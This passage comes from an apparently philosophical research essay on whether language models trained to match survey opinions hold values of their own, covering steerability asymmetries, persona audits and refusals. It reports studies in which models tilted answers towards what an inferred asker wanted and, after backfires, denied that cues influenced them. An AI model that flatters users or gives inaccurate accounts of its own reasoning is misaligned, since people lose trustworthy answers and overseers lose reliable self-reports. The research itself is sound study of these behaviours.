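Either way, each policy has 60% support, so both models would have zero loss under SubPOP, which scores each question separately. The KL divergence from the linked population to the independent draws is 0.35, slightly more than the loss for predicting a 90/10 split on a question where the true split is 60/40. Spectrum Tuning can penalise a model for treating the answers as independent when a training sequence contains several answers from one person. The average loss on the second answer would be 0.67 for a model that ignored the first answer and 0.32 for one that made the best use of it.

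Researchers could find out which kind of model they have by asking both questions in the same conversation and repeating this in fresh conversations. If the model draws its answers independently, the second answer is "support" 60% of the time regardless of the first. If its views are linked, the second answer is "support" 92% of the time when the first was "support" and 12.5% of the time when the first was "oppose". In 100 conversations, the two answers would match about 52 times with independent draws and 90 times with linked views, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

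Answers that agree in this way suggest a simulated person, though a model could also produce them from a stored table of which answers go together. The table becomes less plausible as the number of questions grows, because twenty questions with two options each have over a million possible combinations of answers. A few attitudes, by contrast, might predict most of what a person says. On an interpretationist account, being able to predict so many answers from a few attitudes is a reason to say that the respondent has those attitudes. But this pattern can only appear in a longer conversation, and SubPOP's exchanges, with their one-letter answers, are too short to contain it.

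A leaning in the network would be visible only across many conversations. Suppose 64% of simulated respondents supported both policies, 4% supported only the first, 4% only the second, and 28% neither. Each respondent's answers would still fit together, but support for each policy would be 68% when it should be 60%. If a similar excess appeared for other populations, including some with the opposite majority, the network would be generating supporters too often. The excess could still be a bad estimate of public opinion rather than a value. If it were a value, both the network and the respondents would have values, and a respondent who opposed both policies would disagree with the network that generated him.

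### Values learned from other people

One could argue that a model's values can't be its own because they came from data. Lederman and Mahowald develop a theory that would support this, which they call bibliotechnism. According to this theory, language models resemble libraries or photocopiers, which pass on human writing without having beliefs or desires. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet only because an author once wrote the name. Similarly, a model's "I support it" might express an opinion only as a photocopied petition does, by reproducing what other people said.

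Lederman and Mahowald consider the theory that language models only pass on content that people have created. They defend it against the objection that models write new sentences, but then raise another problem for it. They asked a model to invent a name for a historical figure and state true facts about that person, and it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". No author had used that name for him, so the model can't have copied the reference. The case is easy to explain if the model intended to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence that models have intentions. Their argument relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. They note that not all philosophers accept this view, and they have some sympathy for the reply that the invented name refers to nothing.

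Learning a value from data doesn't settle whether it is the model's own, since people also learn their values from others. A woman whose parents campaigned against the death penalty may oppose it because of them, and with different parents she might have supported it, but we would still consider the opinion hers. This weakens the argument that a model has no values because training on the opposite target would have reversed its answers.

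Deliberate design doesn't settle whether a value is the model's own either. Parents may set out to raise an honest child, and her honesty can still be her own because they don't decide each thing she says, as a puppeteer decides each movement of a marionette. Similarly, SubPOP's developers intended the model to represent opinions fairly, whereas nobody planned a hidden default, but they don't decide each answer. The puppeteer test therefore need not count against a fair-representation rule.

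### What ownership might require

If a value's origin doesn't decide whether it is the model's own, the way it works now might. Stability is one condition, since a leaning that vanished with every rewording would hardly be a value. Stability isn't enough by itself, because some chat models have a steady habit of choosing whichever option comes first, and that habit isn't a value. A fair-representation rule could be stable, though most of the evidence that it holds across groups comes from survey questions.

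Resistance to change is a harder test to apply. An addict's craving resists change without being something he values. Too much resistance can even count against having an attitude. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that a person who couldn't revise a belief in response to strong evidence wouldn't really believe it. A value should likewise survive flattery and bribes but respond to good reasons. For example, a model with a fair-representation rule might keep its answers in proportion to people's opinions even when majority answers would score better, but give every side equal space when a user explains that she has to prepare for a debate. Whether the rule survives retraining matters less. Deleting SubPOP's added weights would remove the rule, but a person's values are her own even though a brain injury could remove them.

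A value should also guide action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he finds turned off, though he needn't see anything good in doing so. Following Chris Heathwood, they distinguish being disposed to do something from being genuinely attracted to it, and suggest that attraction might require reasoning about how to achieve one's basic goals. A model's fixed tendency to answer "support" looks more like the man's disposition than like genuine attraction.

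A fair-representation rule could pass this test if the model had enough ways to act on it. Suppose an agent has to find 20 speakers for a meeting in the town that splits 70/25/5 on the death penalty, and the one speaker who wants mandatory executions cancels. An agent committed to proportional representation would look for another person with that view, and might move the meeting if nobody could come at short notice. A habit of producing certain frequencies wouldn't explain those steps. Similarly, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats a simple chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as role play, but allows more literal talk of beliefs and goals as systems gain ways to consult the outside world.

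Endorsement on reflection, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of desires about one's own desires, is the hardest condition for a distribution-matched model to meet. Suppose 55% of the target population think an AI system should present opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A perfectly matched model would say yes 55% of the time when asked whether it should do this. It would reject the rule the other 45% of the time, as the rule itself requires. Its answers therefore can't show that it endorses the rule or, for the same reason, a hidden default.

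A model might show that it endorses a value through what it does, for example by noticing that a draft left out a group and correcting it without being asked. Or endorsement might not be necessary. Small children care about fairness long before they can reflect on whether they should, and it would be odd to say that the concern isn't theirs. Better tests seem to be whether the value is stable, guides action, and holds up under the wrong sorts of pressure. A rule of fair representation could pass all these tests, but so could a hidden preference for one side.

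### What would count as evidence

Researchers would look for different evidence under each of the three accounts. In this table, the model's behaviour includes longer tasks, such as writing letters and giving advice, because multiple-choice answers alone give a dispositionalist or an interpretationist very little evidence.

| Account | No first-order values | Only second-order commitments | Hidden defaults |
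|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | The model's behaviour promotes neither side consistently | It takes whatever steps keep views in proportion, including on new tasks | Its behaviour promotes the same side whichever population the prompt names |
| Interpretationism | The survey results and the prompt predict its behaviour as well as any desire would | "It is trying to represent people fairly" predicts behaviour that no survey table covers | "It favours this policy" predicts its errors across unrelated tasks |
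| Representational accounts | Its internal states track what people think, and none works as a goal concerning the policy | A state that represents fair proportions steers many kinds of output | A state that favours one side survives training and still affects what the model does |

Evidence for the first column is about the network rather than the respondents it simulates. If the answers within a conversation fit together as one person's would, someone who accepts Chalmers's view, or Keeling and Street's, could still attribute first-order attitudes to each simulated respondent.

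The accounts differ most clearly when training has completely suppressed a default. Suppose a state that once made the network favour abolition remains, but the added weights cancel its effect on every task and under every prompt. A dispositionalist would say that the model no longer favours abolition, and an interpretationist would have no behaviour left to explain by that preference. The answer is less clear on a representational account, because the state no longer helps produce behaviour but would do so again if someone deleted the added weights.

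## What asymmetric steerability shows

A preference that never appears in a model's ordinary answers might still appear when somebody tries to change those answers. Suppose a juror who says she is undecided changes her vote at the first weak argument for acquittal but is unmoved by equally weak arguments for conviction. The other jurors would suspect that she had wanted to acquit all along. By the same reasoning, a language model that yields more easily to one side would have a hidden preference for that side.

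This inference would be a useful shortcut for studying distribution-matched models, because their ordinary answers follow the population and reveal little else. The relevant experiments all used instruction-tuned chat models, so they can show whether the reasoning is sound but not what a distribution-matched model would do.

### Measuring a push

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measure steerability as a change in log-odds. If a model chooses option A with probability p₀ when the prompt has no cue, and with probability p₁ when a cue favours A, its steerability towards A is

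s(A) = ln[ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ] − ln[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ].

Steerability towards B uses the same formula with the probabilities of choosing B. The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A).

A model might choose A and B equally often without a cue. If a cue for A raises its choice of A to 80%, s(A) is ln(0.8/0.2) − 0 = 1.39. If the matching cue for B raises its choice of B only to 60%, s(B) is ln(0.6/0.4) − 0 = 0.41. The asymmetry, s(B) − s(A), is then −0.98, which means the model is easier to steer towards A. If a cue for A made the model choose A less often, s(A) would be negative, which Blandfort and colleagues call a backfire.

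Log-odds take account of how little room is left near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, because the odds go from about 8:1 to 99:1.

### Matched cues and neutral averages

Blandfort and colleagues tested models from five families (DeepSeek, Grok, GPT-5.2, Llama and Qwen), with and without step-by-step reasoning. In their triage task, the model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as a number of young or old people. They also used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, which poses everyday moral choices. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue favoring one side, and with the same cue reversed to favor the other. Most cues were a single sentence saying, for instance, that the user would prefer to save a particular group, or that people in a recent survey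 had preferred to.

The cues moved choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the questions without a cue changed the results by 1 to 2.5 points.

The researchers then looked at the cases where a model's choices without a cue were not detectably different from 50/50. The model was significantly easier to push one way than the other in 44.4% of these cases on triage, 39.3% on BBQ and 8.8% on DailyDilemmas. The DailyDilemmas result is weak evidence, since about 5% of cases would reach significance by chance. Correcting for the large number of tests lowers the figures to 43.0%, 28.6% and 3.4%. The DailyDilemmas cues were also less direct, because they promoted a value that the options didn't mention.

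A model can be neutral on average and still have a directional tendency, because the average may not reflect its attitude to the two groups. The triage task uses every combination of group sizes from one to ten, and each group is the larger one equally often. A model that always saves more people will therefore choose the young about half the time and look neutral about age. Any attitude it has to age can show only when something makes it depart from that rule. Given a choice between five young people and six old people, DeepSeek saved the old by default. A cue favoring the young led it to save the young in five of eight trials, and a cue favoring the old led it to save the young in six of eight.

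In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 had to choose between treating patients who arrived by private ambulance from a residential community and patients who arrived on foot from a bus terminal. It chose the patients on foot 47% of the time. This rose to 81% when the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat those patients first, and to 88% when it said that the chief preferred the ambulance patients. Perhaps either sentence drew attention to the difference in wealth, which the model otherwise ignored in favour of the number of patients. The inference to a hidden preference looks most reasonable in cases like this, because the model moved towards the same group whichever group the chief was said to prefer.

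### Backfires

Backfires made up 17.7% of the significant effects on triage, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. They were concentrated in particular models. On BBQ, 73% of the significant effects for GPT-5.2 without reasoning were backfires, while DeepSeek hardly ever backfired. On triage, cues against the option a model already favoured backfired twice as often as cues towards it (26.1% versus 13.1%).

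Blandfort and colleagues also asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them, and whether it had worked. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. This figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had only a few backfires on triage, and in 92% of them it said the cue had pushed it the other way. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that a cue had no effect. It isn't evidence of a concealed preference either, because a model can be wrong about why it gave an answer.

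Many of these backfires may happen because the models treat the cue as a sign of bias that they should resist. Their written reasoning often mentions fairness or discrimination. In another pilot, GPT-5.2 had to decide which of two groups of visa applicants to process first, one with ties to a Christian parish and the other to an Islamic centre. It chose the Christian group 89% of the time. When told that the office had usually put the Christian group first, it chose that group only 11% of the time. When told that the office had usually put the Muslim group first, it chose the Christian group 98% of the time. The model went against both cues, yet its asymmetry score is −2.38, which would normally mean that it is easier to steer towards the Muslim group. Experimenters need to report the two steerabilities separately because the difference between them can hide this.

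Even without backfires, the direction of an asymmetry can be hard to reconcile with a hidden preference. On BBQ questions that attach a bad trait to either a rich or a poor person, the models chose the poor person 68% of the time, and they were much easier to steer away from this stereotype than further towards it. If easier steering revealed a hidden preference, these models would have one for the answer they usually avoid. Blandfort and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They describe their method as a probe of choices under pressure, not a direct measurement of values, and point out that an asymmetry may be good if it makes a bias easier to correct.

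### Personas and distance from the target

The cues in those experiments were mostly hints. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) used much stronger prompts, which described at length the beliefs a model was supposed to hold. It tested seven chat models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, on 70 political statements. Twelve system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, described moderate to radical versions of an economic leftist, an economic rightist, a social libertarian and a social authoritarian. A thirteenth condition had no persona. Each model responded to each statement ten times per condition, giving 63,700 answers. The prompt accounted for 88% of the variance in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model accounted for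 less than 3% on each.

These percentages depend on what the experimenter varies, so they don't rule out a default. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts' share is large partly because they designed the personas to cover the whole political range. They contrast their result with an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues, which kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variance.

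Both results could be true of the same models. Suppose one model always scores 4 points higher than another. If switching between two personas changes both models' scores by 40 points, the persona accounts for 99% of the variance. If there are no personas, and switching between two wordings changes both scores by 1 point, the choice of model accounts for 94%. A model can therefore have a small, steady default and still follow almost any persona.

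The personas also moved the models by different amounts. Bućan and colleagues measured how far each model moved from its starting position on a map with economic and society axes, and how close its final position was to the extreme the persona called for. The table gives averages for the most radical personas.

| Persona | Distance moved | Distance still left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
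| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

Measured by distance moved, the models were easier to steer towards the right and towards authority. But six of the seven started on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach the right. A model that starts at 65 on a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left), and follows both personas perfectly, moves 35 points left and 65 points right. On the economic axis, the left-wing persona moved the models less but brought them closer to its target than the right-wing persona did. Bućan and colleagues conclude that reports of models being easier to steer rightwards may reflect only where the models started.

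This explanation works less well for the social personas, since the authoritarian one moved the models further and also left them closer to the target. A libertarian need not be progressive, so a separate axis from authority (0) to liberty (100) is a better measure here than the society axis. On that axis, the models averaged about 56 without a persona, about 6 with the authoritarian persona and about 85 with the libertarian one. The authoritarian persona moved them 89% of the way to its end of the axis, and the libertarian persona moved them only 67%. The starting point alone can't explain this difference. The two persona texts may not have been equally forceful. Making a persona more extreme didn't always strengthen its effect, and five of the seven models ended up less left-wing on the economic axis with the radical leftist persona than with the next milder version.

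### Conservative and progressive askers

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a much larger asymmetry with a much smaller change to the prompt. They gave six chat models 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, either alone or after a sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat and wanted the model's view. Without either sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions. The progressive sentence raised this to between 85% and 93%, and the conservative one lowered it to between 14% and 43%. The conservative sentence moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by Wasserstein distance.

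The hidden-preference inference would imply that all six models have hidden conservative preferences, although they answer like Democrats when told nothing about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest instead that the models were already adapting to an imagined asker. When asked which answer the person asking wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% after the progressive introduction and 19% after the conservative one. If the question alone already suggests a left-leaning researcher, the supposedly neutral condition contains much of the progressive cue, and stating that cue explicitly adds little. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies as evidence of how the models interpret the prompt, not of what computation produced their answers.

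They also argue that if the models had a fixed ideology, the most left-leaning ones should be the hardest to move right. Those models instead moved furthest, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are only six models and the size of a shift depends on where it starts. If all six had ended up in roughly the same place after the conservative introduction, those that began furthest left would have moved the most.

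The asymmetry also reverses when measured by where the answers ended up. After the progressive introduction, 85% to 93% of answers were closer to the asker's party, compared with at most 57% to 86% after the conservative one. Chat models could move further for conservatives and still agree with liberals more often. This may help explain an apparently opposite result in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), where 13 of 15 models followed cues from liberal users more often than cues from conservative users.

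### Starting points and scales

To remove the influence of the starting point, Blandfort and colleagues compared only questions on which the model started exactly between the two options. The asymmetries they found on triage and BBQ are therefore hard to attribute to a lopsided start. Across all their conditions, the strength of a model's initial bias explained at most 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. The relationship also changed direction between benchmarks. Models tended to be easier to push away from the option they already favoured on BBQ and DailyDilemmas, but easier to push further towards it on triage.

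Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, deliberately moved the starting point by giving five chat models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona before adding information about the user. The persona substantially changed a model's initial stance but had limited effect on how far the user's identity or stated opinion then moved it. If starting points explained most differences in steerability, the personas should have changed these shifts more. In a larger set of 13 models, Fu and colleagues also found that the models most affected by a user's stated opinion weren't necessarily those most affected by a label for the user's political group. An asymmetry found with one kind of cue may therefore be absent with another, so a claim about a general preference needs evidence from several kinds.

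On a scale with fixed ends, a model's default score still limits how far prompts can move it in each direction. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), chat models rated government restrictions on people's rights from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 by default, so it could rise 2.73 points but fall only 1.27. When the prompt described it as a staunch defender of government authority, its average rose almost to 5. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 with the same prompt. Overall, a model's default score did not appear to predict how steerable it was. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a likely ceiling effect for security, which models already endorsed so strongly that prompts mostly moved them down. But endorsement of hedonism and most of the rights it tested was easy to raise but hard to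 lower.

The choice of scale can reverse an asymmetry. Suppose a model supports a policy 80% of the time, a cue in favour raises this to 92%, and a cue against lowers it to 66%. The cue against has the larger effect in percentage points (14 versus 12), but the cue in favour has the larger effect in log-odds (1.06 versus 0.72). Neither scale is correct in every case, since log-odds are natural only if a cue multiplies the odds by about the same amount wherever the model starts.

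The size of the asymmetry in Törnberg and Schimmel's result depends heavily on how it is measured. At the midpoints of the ranges they report, the share of answers closer to Democrats rises from 73.5% to 89% after the progressive introduction and falls to 28.5% after the conservative one. The conservative shift is about three times as large as the progressive one in percentage points, less than twice as large in log-odds, and eight times as large in Wasserstein distance. Part of the reason for the large Wasserstein ratio is that their models usually gave a single letter, while the Democrats they were compared with disagreed among themselves. Once a model is giving the letter that best fits Democrats, no cue can bring it any closer.

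If a model starts at 50%, a rise to 80% for A is larger than a rise to 60% for B on any scale that treats the two options alike and always counts a higher percentage as more. The choice among such scales can change the size of the asymmetry but not its direction. If the model starts elsewhere, the experimenter can at least check whether the direction is the same in percentage points and in log-odds.

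### Uneven text and persuadable people

A model may also follow one cue better because its training text contained more relevant writing. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight open chat models with personas from each quarter of the political compass. The economically left-wing, socially authoritarian persona did not move most models in the authoritarian direction. Similarly, when Bućan and colleagues combined positions on the economic and society axes, all seven of their models came closer to a left-wing progressive or a right-wing traditionalist than to the two less familiar combinations. Perhaps people who hold the less familiar combinations write less of the training text, though the questionnaire itself may also link the two axes.

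An experimenter can check for this by asking the model to predict how real people with the unfamiliar views answered a survey. If it predicts badly, it may be failing to follow the persona because it doesn't know those views well. The experimenter can also repeat the test in other languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) found that the same open chat model can have significantly different political leanings in different languages. Samway and colleagues found that models were on average most steerable in English, perhaps because so much of their training was in English, but that Claude Sonnet 4 was least steerable in English. A preference of the network as a whole should persist across languages more than an effect of how much training text there was in each language.

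Running the cues on the pretrained model would show whether the asymmetry was there before assistant training, though not whether it was a value.

Cues that seem symmetrical may also deserve different responses. All 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* followed a cue more readily when the user claimed to be an expert than a novice. The paper treats at least some of this asymmetry as appropriate, because a careful assistant should be firmer with an expert and hedge more with a beginner.

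The last rival explanation, that people themselves may be easier to move one way than the other, matters most for a distribution-matched model. Suppose that 100 people split evenly on a policy, and that 10 of the 50 supporters and 30 of the 50 opponents are wavering. An argument for the policy that wins over every wavering opponent raises support to 80%. An equally good argument against it wins over every wavering supporter and raises opposition to 60%. These are the same figures as in the first example, with an asymmetry of 0.98, but this population has no hidden preference. The asymmetry arises because opponents hold their view less firmly than supporters do.

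An ideal simulator of this population would reproduce the asymmetry, so a model that moved equally in both directions would be inaccurate. The only good control is to show the same arguments to people. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to see an argument for the policy, an argument against it or no argument, and compare how far their opinions shift with how far the model's answers do.

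### The neutral point for a distribution-matched model

In the chat-model experiments, 50% is a sensible neutral point because nobody expects a model to favour one group over another. For a distribution-matched model, the neutral point is the target distribution. If 70% of a population support a policy, a model that supports it 70% of the time has no leaning relative to its target, and one that supports it 50% of the time leans 20 points towards opposition.

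A model can respond equally to opposite cues and still show unequal changes in percentage points. If the cues each change the log-odds by exactly 1, a model that starts at 70% rises to 86% with one cue and falls to 46% with the other. Someone who expected the 16-point rise and the 24-point fall to be equal would wrongly report an asymmetry.

How far the model's answers should move depends on the cue. If the cue names a different group, the answers should move to that group's distribution. If it contains an argument, they should move as far as the argument would move the population. If a user says she would be happy to hear "support", the correct shift is less clear, because real respondents sometimes adjust their answers to please an interviewer. The experimenter can avoid this problem by telling the model to reproduce the results of a survey that closed last year. Nothing a user says now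 can change those results, so the correct shift is zero in both directions.

### A test with people and a trained model

A suitable experiment would start with a model fine-tuned from pretrained weights on survey distributions, as in SubPOP. The researchers would choose policies on which the model's answers closely match the target when the prompt contains no cue. They would include groups with opposite majorities, as in the mirrored-target test for hidden defaults. For each policy, they would write one argument for and one against, then test each argument on the model and on people from those groups. The following results are invented.

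| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Shift towards support (log-odds) | Shift towards opposition (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% support | 78% | 55% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Model | 70% support | 85% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The model is easier to move towards support than towards opposition, while the opposite is true of the people. It moves 0.47 further than they do in favour and about 0.2 less against, so its asymmetry differs from theirs by 0.67. Without the human results, the experimenter would have seen only the gap of about 0.45 between the model's own two shifts and would have underestimated the discrepancy.

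Most of the statistical uncertainty would come from the human sample, because the experimenter can read the model's probabilities directly. Both shifts are calculated from the human result with no argument, so an error in it counts twice. With 1,000 people in each of the three conditions, the human asymmetry in this example has a standard error of about 0.17. A discrepancy of 0.67 would be clear at that sample size, but it would take nearly 3,000 people per condition to put a discrepancy of 0.2 two standard errors from zero.

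A discrepancy on one policy in one group could still come from a bad guess about how persuadable people are. The closed-survey version helps because a model that understands the task doesn't have to guess this. If remarks in favour of a policy moved its answers and equally strong remarks against it did not, the difference would need another explanation, such as a default or an unevenness in the training text. The same test bears on the second-order view. A model committed to representing a population should ignore both remarks but change its answers when the user supplies a corrected count of the survey. Passing would be an achievement, since single sentences moved ordinary chat models' answers by more than ten points on average.

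Comparing the groups with opposite majorities would help identify the cause of any remaining asymmetry. If the model is too easy to push towards support in both, that is some evidence for the hidden-defaults view, especially if the effect also appears in other languages and with other kinds of cue. If the model is too easy to push towards support in one group and towards opposition in the other, the asymmetry would not suggest that it favours a side on the policy.

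## What refusals show

When a politician who talks freely about taxes won't discuss abortion, listeners assume she has a view she would rather not share. One could draw the same inference when a language model declines to answer a question. Santurkar and colleagues write that any response, "including refusal", encodes an opinion. But a distribution-matched model may refuse because some people decline to answer survey questions and it has learned to answer as people do.

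### "Refused" as a survey answer

In the SubPOP question about women losing promotions to less qualified men, "Refused" is option E. If 1% of Southerners skipped the question, a model that picks E in 1 draw out of 100 matches their refusal rate. Its refusals are then no more evidence of its own values than its other answers are.

Refusals of this kind are rare. One question that Suh and colleagues print is about how well the designers of AI programs take account of the experiences and views of Asian adults. About 0.8% of white respondents refused to answer, while 51% chose "Not sure". A model could match these respondents well while often choosing "Not sure", but not while refusing 10% of the time.

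It is unclear whether SubPOP's training teaches a model to refuse at human rates. The paper defines the loss over all the listed options, including E, the refusal option. But the *Dataset Card for SubPOP* lists the refusal rate separately from the response distribution, which adds up to 1, and in the paper's printed examples the options other than E already total about 1. What a refusal shows depends on how the training handles E. If the target gives E its 1%, the model learns to refuse that often. If E stays in the loss with a target of zero, training pushes refusals towards zero, and any that remain are errors. If the loss covers only the other letters, training puts no direct pressure on E.

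Training constrains refusals only loosely, even when the target includes them. Suppose a model refuses 5% of the time when people refuse 1%, and otherwise matches their answers perfectly. Its loss is 0.025, only slightly more than the loss for answering 50/50 when people split 60/40.

The published scores don't settle the matter either. Wasserstein distance requires ordered options, and "Refused" has no natural place on a scale from "Very likely" to "Very unlikely". The scoring also covers only the option letters, so it would miss a refusal in words, such as a reply that began with an apology.

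Human refusals may differ by party. Borgschulte and his co-authors found a political cycle in refusals of the Current Population Survey, a large US survey, although partisanship didn't explain the surge in refusals after 2009. They studied people who decline the whole survey, leaving no answers for a model to match. If people also skip single questions along party lines, an accurate model will refuse more often when matching one party's answers than the other's.

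### Four readings of a refusal

When a model refuses to answer, it may be reproducing human non-response, or it may be following a policy left over from assistant training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained its models. In one, Claude says of subjects such as abortion and gun control, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". A distribution-matched model built from a chat model might keep a habit like this.

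A refusal could also express a second-order commitment not to misrepresent a group. A model might decline to speak for Hindu Americans because it has too little information about them. This would have some justification, since Hindus made up only 0.9% of respondents in one wave of the Pew panel, and the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B matched their answers less closely than those of white respondents (an average distance of 0.160, compared with 0.097).

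Finally, the model might object to the content itself. It would then decline to argue for the death penalty because it is against it, no matter who was supposed to be speaking.

| Reading | Do refusals match human rates? | Do they vanish if training starts from a pretrained model? | Do they fall equally on both sides? | Do they change with the population named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-response | Yes, question by question | No | Only if people on both sides refuse equally often | Yes, following each population's own rate |
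| Policy from assistant training | Only by chance | Yes | Yes, if the policy covers a whole topic | Little, because the topic stays the same |
| Commitment not to misrepresent | No | No, if the survey training taught it | Yes, for groups the model knows equally well | Yes, rising where the model knows less |
| First-order objection | No | Only if assistant training caused it | No | They follow the opinion, whichever group holds it |

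Comparing starting points is the most direct test for a leftover policy. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the right pair of models, the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, but didn't compare their refusals. The test could mislead with newer models. If the pretraining text includes transcripts of chatbots refusing requests, a pretrained model may have learned to refuse without any assistant training.

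Some refusals come from a filter outside the network. Bućan and colleagues note that researchers have documented censorship of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in models of Chinese origin, and that hard content filters may be responsible. Such a filter reveals the operator's policy but nothing about the network's values.

Refusals caused by a policy can also be hard to tell from refusals caused by an objection. A rule against giving opinions on immigration affects both sides equally, but a rule against demeaning immigrants will lead to refusals mostly when the model is asked to speak for people who want fewer immigrants. The same pattern would appear if the model objected to those people's opinions.

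One-sided refusals also skew the model's answers away from the human distribution they are supposed to match. Suppose a population splits 60/40 in favour of a policy, and a model refuses 20 times in 100 draws. If the refusals replace 12 "support" answers and 8 "oppose" answers, the remaining 48 and 32 still split 60/40. If all 20 replace "oppose" answers, 60 "support" and 20 "oppose" answers remain, so 75% are in favour. An experimenter who discards refusals, as Bućan and colleagues do, would see a lean towards support, while one who counts them as neutral would see a milder lean. Either way, only a separate count of refusals for each side would reveal the cause.

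### When Claude resists its users

Evidence about refusals in ordinary use comes from chat models. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and labelled the values in them. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, and they make no claim about what lies inside the model.

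Claude supported the user's values, strongly or mildly, in 43% of these conversations. It resisted them mildly in 2.4% and strongly in 3.0% (about 9,200 conversations). Many users expressed no values, and among conversations where users did, Claude resisted them mildly or strongly in about one in twelve.

Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful, explicit or unethical material. These users were unusually likely to express values the labelling model called "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism". Claude tended to respond with "ethical boundaries" and "constructive engagement", and it responded to "deception" with values such as "harm prevention" and "honesty". When the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of supportive conversations but only 1.2% of strongly resistant ones.

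Claude also stated its values outright more often when it resisted users or reframed their concerns. Huang and colleagues suggest that these moments reveal a model's priorities more clearly, because a model can leave its values implicit when it is simply helping but has to explain itself when it resists. They compare this to the psychologist Milton Rokeach's idea that people's values are most apparent when someone challenges them.

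The suggestion is plausible, but the labels don't show why Claude refused. The labelling model was instructed to count any refusal as strong resistance, a category defined by opposition to the user's values. A refusal caused by a fixed policy or by inability would therefore go into the same category as a real objection. The reasons Claude gives for refusing might also be phrases it learned along with the policy.

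Refusals can be hard to interpret, as an example that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate their labels shows. A user asked a chatbot to prove that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam. The chatbot replied that it was not appropriate for an AI language model to take a position on a religious matter, then explained that Islamic scholars disagree and recommended consulting one. The labelling model listed "epistemic humility" and "neutrality" among the chatbot's values, but the reply could equally have come from a policy of staying out of religious disputes or a commitment not to misrepresent scholars who disagree. The labelling model also classed the exchange as neutral acknowledgement, although the chatbot had declined to do what the user asked.

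Huang and colleagues also draw a cautious inference from the absence of refusals. They say that if Claude agrees to write a prayer, this implies some acceptance of the values in it, since Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with. They distinguish this acceptance from endorsing the prayer. The inference reveals little about the values of a distribution-matched model. If the model readily speaks for both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, its willingness can't show which side it favours, or whether it favours either.

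Anthropic trains Claude to have a character, including a concern about harm. The study therefore shows what refusals can look like in a model whose developers wanted it to have values, but it can't settle whether a model trained from pretrained weights to match survey answers has values of its own.

### Paired political prompts

Developers look for uneven refusals by making similar requests from opposing political positions. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts covered 150 topics and included requests for arguments, persuasive essays and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, and any failure to help or answer counted as a refusal. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3%. Grok 4 hardly ever refused.

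These totals don't show which side's prompts were refused. If a model refused 135 of 2,700 prompts (5%), the refusals could be split almost evenly between the two sides or all be of conservative prompts. Anthropic's separate score for even-handedness compares the depth and quality of the two replies in a pair, so refusing only one side should lower it. Llama 4 scored 66%, while the two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored between 94% and 97%.

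Refusals probably explain only part of Llama's low score. If 9% of its replies were refusals, they affected at most 18% of the pairs, since each pair has two replies. If the score is the share of pairs that the grader judged even-handed, 34% of Llama's pairs failed, so some must have failed even though Llama attempted the task in both replies.

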